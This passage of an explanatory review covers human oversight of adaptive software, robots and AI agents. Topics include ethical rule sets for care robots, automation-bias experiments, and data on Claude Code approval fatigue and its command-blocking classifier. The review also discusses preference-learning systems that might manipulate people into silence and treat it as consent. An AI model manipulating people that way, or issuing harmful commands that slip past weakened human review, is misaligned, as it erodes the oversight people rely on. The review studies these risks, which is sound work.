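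The managing system may prompt the operator for input while it learns, and the second layer may prompt stakeholders to confirm the labels on its data, but both are optional. The design has no step in which a person approves the new model before it takes over. This is deliberate, because Gheibi and Weyns regard human intervention as slow and costly, and they designed the system partly to avoid it.

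A statistical test can detect a change in the data without identifying the cause. If a damaged antenna causes the losses, raising the power would hide a fault that somebody should repair. The operator may also know that the construction work ends on Friday. The optional request to confirm a label would be a good time to ask her about the change, provided that she learns what has changed and can answer "this is a fault" as well as "this is new".

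Retraining also leaves the goals unchanged. If the sensors begin to carry fire alarms, the owner may want delivery to count for more than 0.8, but the second layer updates only the predictions. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) addresses a case in which the gap between the software's goals and the owner's wishes could widen. Uncertainties shift the qualities of the available options, and new classes of option can appear. Past data may help predict how the new options will perform, but the owner may never have considered whether they are acceptable.

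Drift also exposes a conflict between adapting and explaining. XRL-DINE needs Q-values, and a system that learns them typically explores less as it settles down. If the shop moves to slower servers, somebody or something has to notice and make the software explore again. According to Metzger and colleagues, policy-based methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, can adapt to such a change without an engineer's help. But XRL-DINE doesn't work with those methods, so an owner who chooses one to cope with drift may be unable to use XRL-DINE to explain the software.

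### Teamwork with rescue drones

The dashboards and chatbots help someone who has stopped to look at a decision. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) is about people who have to act while the system is running. It adds work for people, or information about them, to each step of the MAPE-K loop, and illustrates the result with drones that search for drowning victims.

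| Step | What teamwork adds |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects people's goals, instructions, workload and response times |
| Analyse | Shows people current tasks and past decisions, and ranks alerts |
| Plan | Lets people alter the plan, and adjusts alerts if their responses slow down |
| Execute | Divides the work between people and drones |

Suppose a drone finds a victim and could drop a flotation device. A person in the loop would have to order the delivery, and a person on the loop could cancel it. If the drone and the rescuers work as a team, they pool what they know before deciding. Sharing information matters if a boat is about to reach the victim, because the falling device could get in the way.

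The drones also refer some sightings to a person. Their image-recognition software gives each sighting a confidence score and a reliability score, which falls when the image is noisy or unlike the training data. If reliability is low, a person watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting. If nobody replies in time, the system logs a human failure to respond and responsibility returns to the drone. The software can therefore be left to judge the sightings it rated least reliable, and the lapse is logged as a human failure even if the person was busy with another drone.

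Each drone explains its adaptations with a template that combines an event, a response and a reason, such as mist, a descent of 8 metres and poor visibility. The resulting sentences are easier to understand than XRL-DINE's charts, mainly because the drones' adaptations are easier to explain. The drones' software already contains the reason that goes in the template, while a learned policy contains only values or weights, from which a tool must reconstruct a reason.

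Cleland-Huang and colleagues also discuss how people and software can work against each other, as the pilots and MCAS did on Lion Air 610. In their example, sunlight on a river disturbs a drone's altitude readings and triggers an emergency landing. The operator orders it to climb, its automatic control resumes, and it starts to land again. They suggest that the system detect this cycle and restrict the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. This would help even when explanations fail and the operator doesn't understand why the drone keeps descending. They support their proposals with worked examples from their own drone system, but did not measure whether the proposals helped rescuers make better decisions.

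### Searching the record

An operator needs a drone's history to judge whether its descent was a single mistake or part of a pattern. Metzger and colleagues describe several systems that record such histories. García-Domínguez and colleagues proposed storing a self-adaptive system's changing state in a graph that people can query while the system runs or afterwards, as in a forensic investigation. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues later applied the approach to reinforcement learning and used automatic event detection to decide which moments to keep. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) also lists *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*, by the same group.

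At the web shop, an operator could ask for a list of every time the software removed a server, with the response times for the following hour. If three of the last four removals led to an overload, she has reason to block the next one or change the limits. A chart of the latest decision would not have given her that reason, because each removal may have looked reasonable at the time.

She still has to think of the question and write it in a special query language, which is a lot to expect in an emergency. XRL-DINE's flags can suggest where to look, but they respond to conflicts within the reward. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues' event detection saves some searching, though its main purpose is to keep the graph manageable. An investigator may later want a moment that was left out because it seemed unimportant at the time.

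Retraining makes the record harder to keep. Reynolds and colleagues (also described by Metzger and colleagues) store successive versions of a system's model of itself, along with who changed it and why. Learned policies need to be stored the same way, although the method was not designed for reinforcement learning. If the software retrains in May and overwrites the old network, an operator who asks in June about a decision made in April will get an explanation based on the new network, which did not make that decision.

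## Robots and drones whose ethical rules are checked while they run

An owner who can't read a learned policy can still set readable limits on it, as DeepMind and Trane did for water temperatures. Researchers have tried to do the same for privacy, consent and kindness, using rules that a robot checks while it works. A robot can follow a rule about consent if people have done the reasoning beforehand, so it doesn't have to reason about such "unmeasurables" itself, which Elkhatib and Elhabbash doubted software could do. The difficulty is that people may not be able to do all of this reasoning in advance.

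### Rules with exceptions

The most developed approach uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced them in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022) as a first attempt to turn broad principles, such as respect for autonomy, into instructions a machine can follow. Each rule pairs an event with a response and can include exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot. The robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, unless she is undressed. In that case it leaves them closed and tells her why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them.

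Somebody has decided here that privacy usually outweighs a request and that distress outweighs privacy. Anyone can read that ranking and object to it.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team should write such rules. The team first lists what the robot can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users then choose the principles that matter and find a proxy for each, which is something the robot can detect or do that stands for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy might be spoken assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition. The team writes the rules after it has found the proxies.

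Much of the ethical judgement lies in choosing the proxy. If a confused patient mumbles "fine", the robot treats this as assent, even if she didn't understand the question. The team may also discover that the robot lacks a sensor it needs, or that team members can't agree. Calinescu and colleagues would then cancel the project, which they consider a good outcome.

### A fall and a fire

The main example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose its tasks. Two of the robot's rules concern emergencies.

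| When | The robot must | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If she does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

Each rule is sensible by itself, but the rules can conflict. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot may not call until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm sounds, and the robot must call by 12:03, so it has to break one of the rules. If the alarm had sounded at 12:03, the robot could have waited until 12:04 and still met the 12:05 deadline. People reading a list of rules can easily miss a conflict that depends on timing.

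Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban on calling to one minute. That removes the clash, because even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot still has a minute in which it may call. But the change also applies to falls without a fire, where the user's refusal now binds the robot for one minute instead of four. And if there is a fire, the robot may still wait up to a minute because of a refusal she gave before the alarm.

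The team could instead lift the ban whenever the smoke alarm sounds and keep the four minutes for other falls. This would be fairer to the neighbours, who have an interest in the fire call and never refused help. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in describing the running robot, but their revised fall rule doesn't mention it. A checking tool can confirm that either repair works, but not how long a refusal of help should count.

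Worse, the fall rule forbade the robot from calling for help when the user needed it most, because an unconscious person can't assent. In the revised version, the ban applies only if the user is responsive. To find out, the robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning model to check for a response. The readable rule therefore now depends on a learned model whose workings nobody can read. If the model mistakes a groan for an answer, the robot has no duty to call at all, even after the minute is up.

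### More gaps than clashes

Researchers have built tools to find such faults. One kind compares rules in pairs and looks for timings at which the robot can't obey both. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into logic and searches for situations that cause trouble. Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested it on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI (*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, 2024). Checking each system's rules took less than a minute on a laptop.

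| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Gap: the rules allow something their writers wanted to prevent | 38 |
| Conflict: in some situation the system can't obey every rule | 20 |
| Redundancy: a rule adds nothing to the others | 8 |
| Over-restriction: the rules stop the system from doing its job | 2 |

The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand. They probably missed the conflicts because each conflict depended on just two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the system monitored. Machines are better than people at this kind of tedious checking.

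The tool found gaps in the rules of all nine systems, but it is less helpful than this result makes it seem. It finds gaps by comparing the rules with a list of concerns, so it can only find harms that somebody thought to list.

An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules. This is a much wider range of expertise than most software projects can draw on. But all eight also co-wrote the study, a weakness that Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and none took part as a patient or carer.

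Being able to read the rules is of little use to non-engineers unless they can also repair them. With an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC, they often had to guess whether a typing error or an undefined event had caused a problem. The newer version, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), adds error checking and hides irrelevant details. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved faults faster with it than with the early one, though four people is a very small sample.

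Similar clashes appear in other medical examples. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a high-risk patient asks the system to stop monitoring her vital signs, asks for privacy, and does not consent to escalation. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a medication choice in which respecting a person's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. The right action also depends on how urgently the person needs the medicine. They map the choice with stakeholders before writing the exceptions.

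### A second loop around the robot

Most of this work checks the rules before the robot is deployed. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built software that enforces the rules while the robot runs. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. It guides their exercises, delivers their meals and reads their heart rate and glucose trends from a smartwatch. Nine SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules govern how it treats the patients.

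The rules sit in a separate MAPE-K loop that wraps around the robot's own software. It works in four steps:

1. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer passes the conditions to a program that holds the rules in executable form. This program evaluates all the rules together and returns the obligations that now apply.
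3. An executor translates each obligation into tasks that the robot knows how to do.
4. The robot's own planner puts these tasks ahead of whatever it had planned, once the robot is in a state where it can safely change course.

Suppose a patient who cares about privacy is ready to start training. The robot greets her in her own language, closes the door and begins the session. If the room is too warm, it first asks whether it may keep the door open, and begins if she agrees. If she refuses, it closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session, because exercising in the heat could be dangerous.

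This loop mostly adds or replaces tasks, whereas the cooling controllers removed forbidden settings before the software chose among the rest. It blocks an action only where a rule requires the robot to hold back. For example, when a stranger asks for a patient's medical data, the robot has to refuse and explain why. If no rule mentions an action, the robot carries it out.

De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's state as ethically acceptable when no rule is triggered, assuming that the set of rules is complete. The software cannot test that assumption, so it also classifies a situation as acceptable when nobody has written a rule for it.

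The design helps oversight because staff can replace the rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software, and can inspect the log that the enforcer keeps. The loop doesn't depend on how the robot makes its other decisions, so it could also work with a learned policy, though the reported tests didn't include one.

### What 750 correct answers show

For the main test, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out in advance which obligations should follow from each. The software returned the correct obligations every time. The robot received its obligation an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and at most 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that time.

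A delay of a tenth of a second is acceptable for a robot that brings lunch, but it would matter more for a car on a motorway, which travels about three metres in that time. Each time the total number of clauses in the rules doubles, evaluating them also takes roughly four times as long. Evaluating a set the size of the largest that De Sanctis and colleagues found in earlier work still took only about 15 milliseconds.

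These tests simulated the robot's senses, so they don't show how often it would misjudge whether a patient is tired or distressed. The researchers demonstrated a single rule on a real humanoid robot, and that version did not yet handle time limits.

The rule they demonstrated is worth reading closely. It applies when a patient in a training session is not exercising:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
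| No exception applies | Show the next exercise after 1 minute |
| Unless she did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage her |
| Unless the robot has already encouraged her | Ask her on the screen how she wants to continue |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

In the published code, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. For example, a patient might finish every repetition and then feel a sharp pain in her knee. Because she did not do fewer repetitions than expected, the robot ignores the later exceptions and shows her the next exercise. If she stops early because of the pain, the robot first encourages her to carry on.

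De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not call a nurse whenever somebody lacked motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary software, rather than the rules, should handle severe physical problems. That division may be reasonable, but the test could not have revealed a mistake in it. Showing the next exercise to the patient with the sore knee would have counted as one of the 750 correct answers, because the rule requires it.

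Calinescu and colleagues interpret a chain of exceptions differently. For them, the last exception that holds decides the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold, so the robot would alert a nurse in both cases. The two research groups' rules use almost the same words but lead to opposite treatment for an injured patient. A nurse who approved the rule in plain English would have no reason to suspect that it had two meanings.

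De Sanctis and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, then validated them by interviewing four outside experts. All four were computer scientists who had published on SLEEC rules, and no nurse took part. The experts improved the wording, added a rule and disagreed about whether the clause on sharing data protects a patient's autonomy or just follows the law.

They were less well placed to judge the rule about snacks. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes and her glucose isn't low, the robot explains why she can't eat now. De Sanctis and colleagues mark this rule as taking away some of her dignity and autonomy for the sake of her health. They may be right that the diet justifies that loss, but she is an adult and might disagree.

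An earlier paper on translating the rules into logic, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), warns that a full ethical review of the whole system is still essential. Such a review should look for problems like the one in the sore knee example, where the fault lies between the rules and the rest of the software.

### What the law leaves open

Autili and colleagues think better rules would not be enough. Gianluca Filippone worked on both their paper and the enforcement software, so this is partly a debate within one research community. Their argument starts from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the limits that law, regulation and safety requirements impose, including any legal duty of human oversight. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain open within those limits, where several options may be defensible.

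One example is a drone that monitors the environment and changes its own flight paths, sensors and data collection. Aviation rules are hard ethics, and the drone must obey them on every flight. Soft ethics covers questions such as how much the drone may disturb wildlife to get better data, or how close to houses it may film. The answers can differ between a village and a nature reserve, or between the nesting season and winter.

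Autili and colleagues call the resulting problem ethical uncertainty. Designers can't observe everyone's expectations beforehand, and those expectations depend on the situation. Even a clearly stated expectation can have more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, the drone's owner could survey the villagers to learn how many want her to respect their privacy, but she still wouldn't know whether blurred images of their gardens respect it.

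They therefore want to treat people's ethical preferences as requirements that change while the system runs. Designers would specify how the drone collects preferences, updates them, detects conflicts and stays within the law, but would leave "empty slots" for the preferences. This would let the drone respond to people its designers never met. It would also mean that a reviewer could examine only the procedure for producing the drone's ethical choices before launch, not the choices themselves.

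### Negotiating a flight plan

When preferences conflict, Autili and colleagues want the system to negotiate among the people affected. Existing automated negotiation software mostly deals with prices or resources, where each side can express what it wants as a number. Privacy and birdlife are harder to compare, and Autili and colleagues warn against reducing such values to a single score.

An invented example shows why the warning matters and why it is hard to follow. A conservation agency, which wants good data, and nearby residents score three flight plans from 0 to 10. An ecologist scores them on behalf of the nesting birds.

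| Plan | Agency | Residents | Birds | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flights every day | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| High flights every day | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| High flights once a week | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 5 |

If the drone picks the highest total, it flies high every day. If it protects whoever does worst, it flies high once a week. If nobody scores the plans for the birds, the totals become 13, 12 and 11, and it flies low every day. The result changes even though nobody changes their scores, because it depends on who takes part and on what counts as a fair way to combine the scores. Somebody has to settle both before the negotiation begins.

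Birds can't take part in the negotiations, and many people won't either. A family may pass through the area once without knowing that the drone collects data. Autili and colleagues recognise that deciding who participates and who represents whom is an ethical matter. They raise the research question of how to include affected people who can't or don't take part, but leave it open. Their paper sets out an agenda and explicitly offers no concrete solution, so nobody has yet tested whether such negotiations would reach an agreement before the drone has to turn.

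Instead of asking people for their preferences, the drone could infer them from what people do, which Autili and colleagues mention as one way to keep preferences up to date. If residents file twenty complaints in May and two in August, they may have come to accept the flights, or they may have given up complaining or stopped sitting in their gardens. Software that infers acceptance might predict the number of complaints in September exactly and still be wrong about what the residents value.

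The operator could show a resident what the software has inferred and ask whether she wants the drone to act on it. If she is dismayed to read that she doesn't mind being filmed, the software has learned how she behaves under the circumstances, not a value she would endorse. A drawback of this check is that the operator would have to keep a record of her supposed values. Autili and colleagues also warn that a system able to learn preferences might manipulate them. For example, constant drone flights might lead people to stop objecting, and the software might then treat their silence as consent.

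### A triage robot with go-betweens

In *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (2024), Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues prefer to have people state their values. They look for ways to give people more influence over adaptive software. Rogério de Lemos, a co-author, had written about the point of no return four years earlier.

Boltz and colleagues apply their idea to DAiSY, a robot for hospital emergency departments. Patients can register with it instead of queueing for a nurse. It collects medical information, such as vital signs, and passes it to a system that helps decide who needs treatment first. The researchers would add two pieces of software between the patient and that system, and an independent body outside it.

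A Connector would represent the patient and remain entirely under her control. She would tell it, for example, how the hospital may use her data. It would keep a model of her values and update it when she changed her mind. Because she supplies this information, the triage system would not have to build a profile of her. Clinicians would also have Connectors, for matters such as overtime and how the hospital measures their productivity.

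A Mediator would check that decisions comply with the law and look for compromises between the goals of patients, clinicians and the triage system. An outside ethics committee would check that all the parts, especially the Mediator, work as they should. If no compromise is possible, the system should fall back on a policy that uses the software very little or blocks it altogether. In a hospital, that could mean going to the nurse.

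DAiSY exists as a prototype, but the Connectors, the Mediator and the auditing arrangement are only a proposal. Boltz and colleagues leave open who would own and run them. This is a large gap, because a Connector that the hospital supplies and maintains might not faithfully represent a patient in a dispute with the hospital.

The paper's example of a compromise is a patient who voluntarily gives up her place to an elderly patient with similar or lower priority. Her offer is kind, and ordinary triage software would have no way to accept it. However, accepting it can delay other patients. Say she is third in the queue and swaps places with an elderly man who is fifth. The patient in fourth place stays fourth. If the man's examination takes 40 minutes and hers would have taken 10, the fourth patient waits half an hour longer because of a swap he had no part in.

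The Mediator could consult a model of the fourth patient's values before allowing the swap, but only if he has one. If he registered with the nurse because he distrusts the robot, he has no Connector to negotiate for him. The ethics committee might later notice that such patients wait longer, provided the hospital's records show who registered with whom. A hard limit could protect him sooner, such as a rule that no swap may delay anyone outside it by more than five minutes. The generous patient would also need a hard limit, in case she underrates her own chest pain.

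A stated preference isn't necessarily a considered value. The patient may offer her place because she feels embarrassed to be there, and regret it an hour later. Boltz and colleagues cite research that uses surveys of personality and ethical outlook to sort people into profiles that predict their behaviour online. They also cite a questionnaire that records people's reasons along with their choices. For a Connector, the reasons seem more useful, because a patient can reconsider a reason and decide it was a bad one.

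### Reflection inside the loop

That kind of second look is central to *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, by Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2024). They argue that moral reasoning "cannot (and, arguably, should not)" be fully automated, because machines lack the necessary feel for context. They also argue that if a system adapts its moral behaviour by itself, the people responsible will probably stop understanding it.

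Their proposal keeps the MAPE-K loop but changes its shared knowledge, using new content that comes from wide reflective equilibrium, a method that draws on the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their moral principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories about the world. When these conflict, they revise whichever seems weakest, and repeat this until all three agree.

A care home could apply this to ALMI's fall rule, which rests on the principle that a refusal of help deserves respect. The robot might obey a resident's refusal, and the staff might later judge that leaving her on the floor was wrong. The relevant background theory is what doctors know about how clearly people think just after a fall. The staff might conclude that the robot should ask twice before it accepts a refusal, or that the resident knew her own mind and their own judgement was mistaken. An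 enforcement program can't reach either conclusion, because it applies the rule without evaluating it.

In the loop that Jonker and colleagues describe, either the person or the software can raise a concern during monitoring. They explain the problem to each other during analysis and discuss what to change during planning. The person makes the final decision, and the system logs the reasons. Both must also check at regular intervals whether the system still meets the moral criteria.

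An imagined extension of the Pocket Negotiator, an existing program that helps people bargain, illustrates the idea. A fairly well-off user wants to be fair to a poorer opponent and decides that fairness means giving more to whoever needs more. The software helps her make generous offers, but her opponent rejects one that clearly favours him, and the software reports that he seems to want an equal deal. She talks to him and realises that she has hurt his pride. She then adds a side job he can do for her, so that he gets what he needs and both gain equally.

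The software detected the pattern in his bids and correctly inferred what he wanted. Without the conversation, it could not have found out why he wanted it or come up with the side job. Jonker and colleagues also note that negotiators may hide their real preferences because they fear exploitation or want more than their share. So neither what people do nor what they tell a machine is a reliable guide to their values, and somebody may have to ask them.

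This takes time that many systems don't have. Jonker and colleagues mention fraud-detection software that analyses thousands of records a second, and a car that suddenly asks its driver to take over. They also concede that people who rarely need to reflect may become distracted or lose interest. Regular reviews avoid the problem of speed, since the care home's staff can discuss the fall rule when they have time, but they don't keep the staff interested. If the robot holds back one call in three months and nobody is hurt, a busy home will probably cancel the review before most other meetings.

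## Experiments on how supervision weakens as machines take over decisions

If a care home keeps cancelling its reviews, supervision of the robot ends without anyone deciding to end it. Psychologists studied this kind of decline in factories and cockpits long before software learned its own policies. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made an argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that researchers now apply to AI agents. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran normal production and an operator took over when something went wrong.

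### What automation leaves to the operator

Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they understand. Operators keep the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest. They also have to monitor the automatic controls and take over if the controls fail. Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at both.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. She also has little idea of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to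 an alarm doesn't have that time.

Research going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

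The job is also contradictory in that the operator must check a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better than she does. She can't follow those decisions as they happen, so at best she can judge whether the results look acceptable. In 1983 an engineer with enough time could at least read the controller's rules, but that may be impossible with a learned policy.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift to preserve their skills. If managers found that laughable, they would have to provide a simulator instead. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

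The web shop's operator could practise by choosing the number of servers herself for an hour each week, before she sees what the software would have chosen. Bainbridge reported no trial of her suggestion, so it remains unclear how much practice is enough. At one plant she knew of, the operators practised on their own initiative by switching the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

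### A scale from gathering information to acting

Bainbridge mostly compared automated plants with manual ones, but most real systems are partly automated. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation by how much it leaves to a person. At a low level, the computer offers her several options. At higher levels, it chooses one and may carry it out unless she vetoes it. At the top level, it decides alone. Later researchers divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. These stages resemble the four steps of the MAPE-K loop.

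| Stage | Example in a hospital | Closest step in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Alerts staff to an abnormal symptom | Monitor |
| Analysing it | Combines the symptoms into a diagnosis | Analyse |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a treatment | Plan |
| Carrying it out | Delivers the drug through an automated pump | Execute |

A system counts as more automated if it reaches a later stage or a higher level within a stage, but this doesn't rank every pair of systems. For example, it isn't clear whether a program that fully automates diagnosis but leaves treatment to a doctor is more or less automated than one that suggests a treatment but leaves diagnosis to the doctor.

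### What 18 experiments found

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, to test whether more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect" because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment it calculated Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and therefore three pairs. If more automation improves performance in two pairs and worsens it in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. A tau of 1 means performance improved in every pair, and −1 means it worsened in every pair. The team counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

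| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work and, less consistently, with worse performance after a breakdown. Awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Tau measures how consistently performance changed, not how much, so an owner can't use these figures to estimate how much longer a tired operator would need to restore a website.

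The losses seemed to grow sharply when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This is probably because people who choose an action themselves have to work out what is going on, which they need to know if the automation fails.

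The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of those six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers carried out both, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Two experiments are not enough to establish the finding, but if it is right, the web shop's operator would lose more when the software starts choosing how many servers to run than when it starts predicting traffic.

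### Students, pilots and reactor operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness of the situation, and none found that automation affected it.

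They also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. A computer helped the crews follow procedures, with four degrees of automation, including none. The crews' awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the computer assistant never failed. A valve failed, and the assistant was there to help the crews manage it. In the terms of self-adaptive software, the managed system broke while the managing system kept working. More help from a working assistant could easily improve a crew's response to a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

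Wickens and colleagues also point out that the test of awareness asked which measurements mattered, but not what their current values were. They add that with only eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

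The objection about the valve is convincing, but it does not make the student experiments more realistic, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work. Both kinds of failure happen in software operations. If a server crashes while the managing system works normally, more automation probably helps. If the managing system learns to shut down a server that customers need, the operator has to notice without the system's help and perhaps choose the settings herself.

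Laboratory experiments also reveal little about skill loss. Students who learn a task for an experiment have no long-practised skill to lose, so when they perform poorly after a breakdown, it is mostly because of what they failed to notice or never learned. An operator who hasn't configured a server by hand for three years has also lost some skill, and the 18 experiments can't show how quickly that happens.

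### Complacency and automation bias

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that experience protects pilots and other professionals from these effects less than might be expected. Complacency, or checking automation too little, affects both novices and experts, and simple practice doesn't remove it. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

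Automation bias affects experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. It causes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, a web shop's operator might never look at response times in a remote region. In an error of commission, the operator follows bad advice from the machine, for example by approving a request to close the regional server.

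Experiencing automation failures may help people more than hearing warnings about them. Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that exposing people to automation failures during training affects how they later work with the automation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so a good training programme might achieve better results than they did.

Giving the operator less to do isn't a simple solution either. She tends to neglect the automation when she has other work, but if monitoring is her only task, she can sustain her attention for only half an hour.

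### How often people approve an agent's requests

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, have produced much larger records of human supervision than any laboratory. The best-documented case is Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that approving so many requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

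Users approved 93 percent of the agent's requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic gave a figure of 97 percent in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The rise might mean that people were paying less attention, or that the agent was making fewer bad requests.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes trust building gradually, but notes that some users may have changed a default setting they didn't like.

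The same users interrupt more often. A jc-aiwiki summary of the study gives an interruption rate of 5 percent at around 10 sessions and about 9 percent among experienced users. They move from being in the loop to being on it, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they step in when something seems unusual. This is more encouraging than the approval rates, because someone who interrupts must have been watching. But an interruption may also correct a misunderstanding about the task, and the rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

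The website Hyrax describes a test in which Anthropic knew which commands were harmful. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. An automatic classifier, a program that decides which commands to block, caught 937, or 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

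Fatigue explains only part of this result. Testers who had just started already missed five out of six dangerous commands, so regular breaks would at best have kept them at that level. They may not have recognised the danger, or may not have read the commands closely. Testers also have less to lose than developers working on their own files. Even so, a 17 percent detection rate is far too low for a check that many users relied on for safety.

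Anthropic used these findings to justify making the classifier's "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. The company had a commercial reason to prefer these findings, because it sells the product and benefits if agents can run longer without waiting. The 89 percent figure also doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands.

Claude Code still goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The user gets no requests while things go well and takes over in the sessions where the agent has tried the most questionable actions, which is Bainbridge's irony in a new setting.

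### What an approval rate hides

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful, and the reviewer never refuses a harmless request.

| Harmful requests caught | Missed per day | One miss every | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 5 days | 99.1% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 20 hours | 99.6% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 1.7 | 14 hours | 99.9% |

The second reviewer lets through six times as many harmful requests as the first, yet their approval rates differ by half a percentage point. A manager who saw only those rates couldn't tell which reviewer was better at catching harmful requests. We should expect a high approval rate when nearly all requests are harmless, so the 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't prove that they had stopped reading.

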